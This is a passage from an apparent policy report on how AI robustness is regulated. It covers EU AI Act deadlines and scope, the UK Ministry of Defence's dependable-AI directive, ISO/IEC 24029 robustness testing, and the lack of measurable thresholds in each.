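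These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that both dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead provides for equivalent requirements to move into the EU's machinery regulation.

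Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration, but not every system in these fields is high-risk:

- For electricity supply, it covers safety components. A recital of the original Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so the company's file scanner is probably not high-risk. A network that protects a turbine from dangerous settings probably is.
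- For biometrics, it covers remote identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. It excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so an ordinary passport gate may fall outside it.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A reconnaissance drone that the police also use would lose this exemption.

Companies can show compliance most easily by following harmonised standards, because doing so creates a legal presumption that they meet the corresponding requirements. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research counts one published standard, which covers quality management, and the rest are still in development. So no harmonised standard yet defines an "appropriate" level of robustness.

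### Defence rules and voluntary guidance

The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, so defence ministries write their own rules. The UK's Ministry of Defence set out its rules in the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

Project teams must define performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and test both old and new behaviour after an update. If the final hardware differs from the test hardware, they must analyse and deal with the differences. They must withdraw a system that operates outside acceptable bounds, and must not adopt AI that they cannot assure well enough. Projects with the most serious ethical risks need approval from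 the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, from ministers.

The cover note weakens this somewhat by describing the directive as in many ways an ideal end state and allowing teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. The rules may also change, since MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record a discussion about refreshing the ministry's approach to AI.

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of the 24029 series, describes six steps for testing robustness: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the system has met the goals. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no network can achieve, so the usefulness of an assessment depends on the goals the user writes down. It recommends combining statistical tests, formal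 proofs and practical trials. The second part, published in 2023, covers formal methods.

| Document | Status | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None; providers declare their own accuracy |
| MOD directive | Binding within the ministry where it uses "must" | None; each project sets its own targets |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Advice | None, except in a fictional example |
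| ISO/IEC 24029, part 1 | Background information | None; the user sets the goals |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Voluntary guidance | None; it supplies common terms for attacks and defences |

A contract can make any of these documents binding between a buyer and a supplier, but the buyer still has to add numerical requirements, and these may cover little. The operational technology guidance gives a fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures. Its success measures include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but the only requirement for errors is that false alarms be "rare".

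MOD also suggests setting the minimum performance of a new system at the level of the system it replaces. This works only if the old system was good enough. A border agency that took the passport officers' 14% error rate as its standard would approve a gate that let through one impostor in seven.
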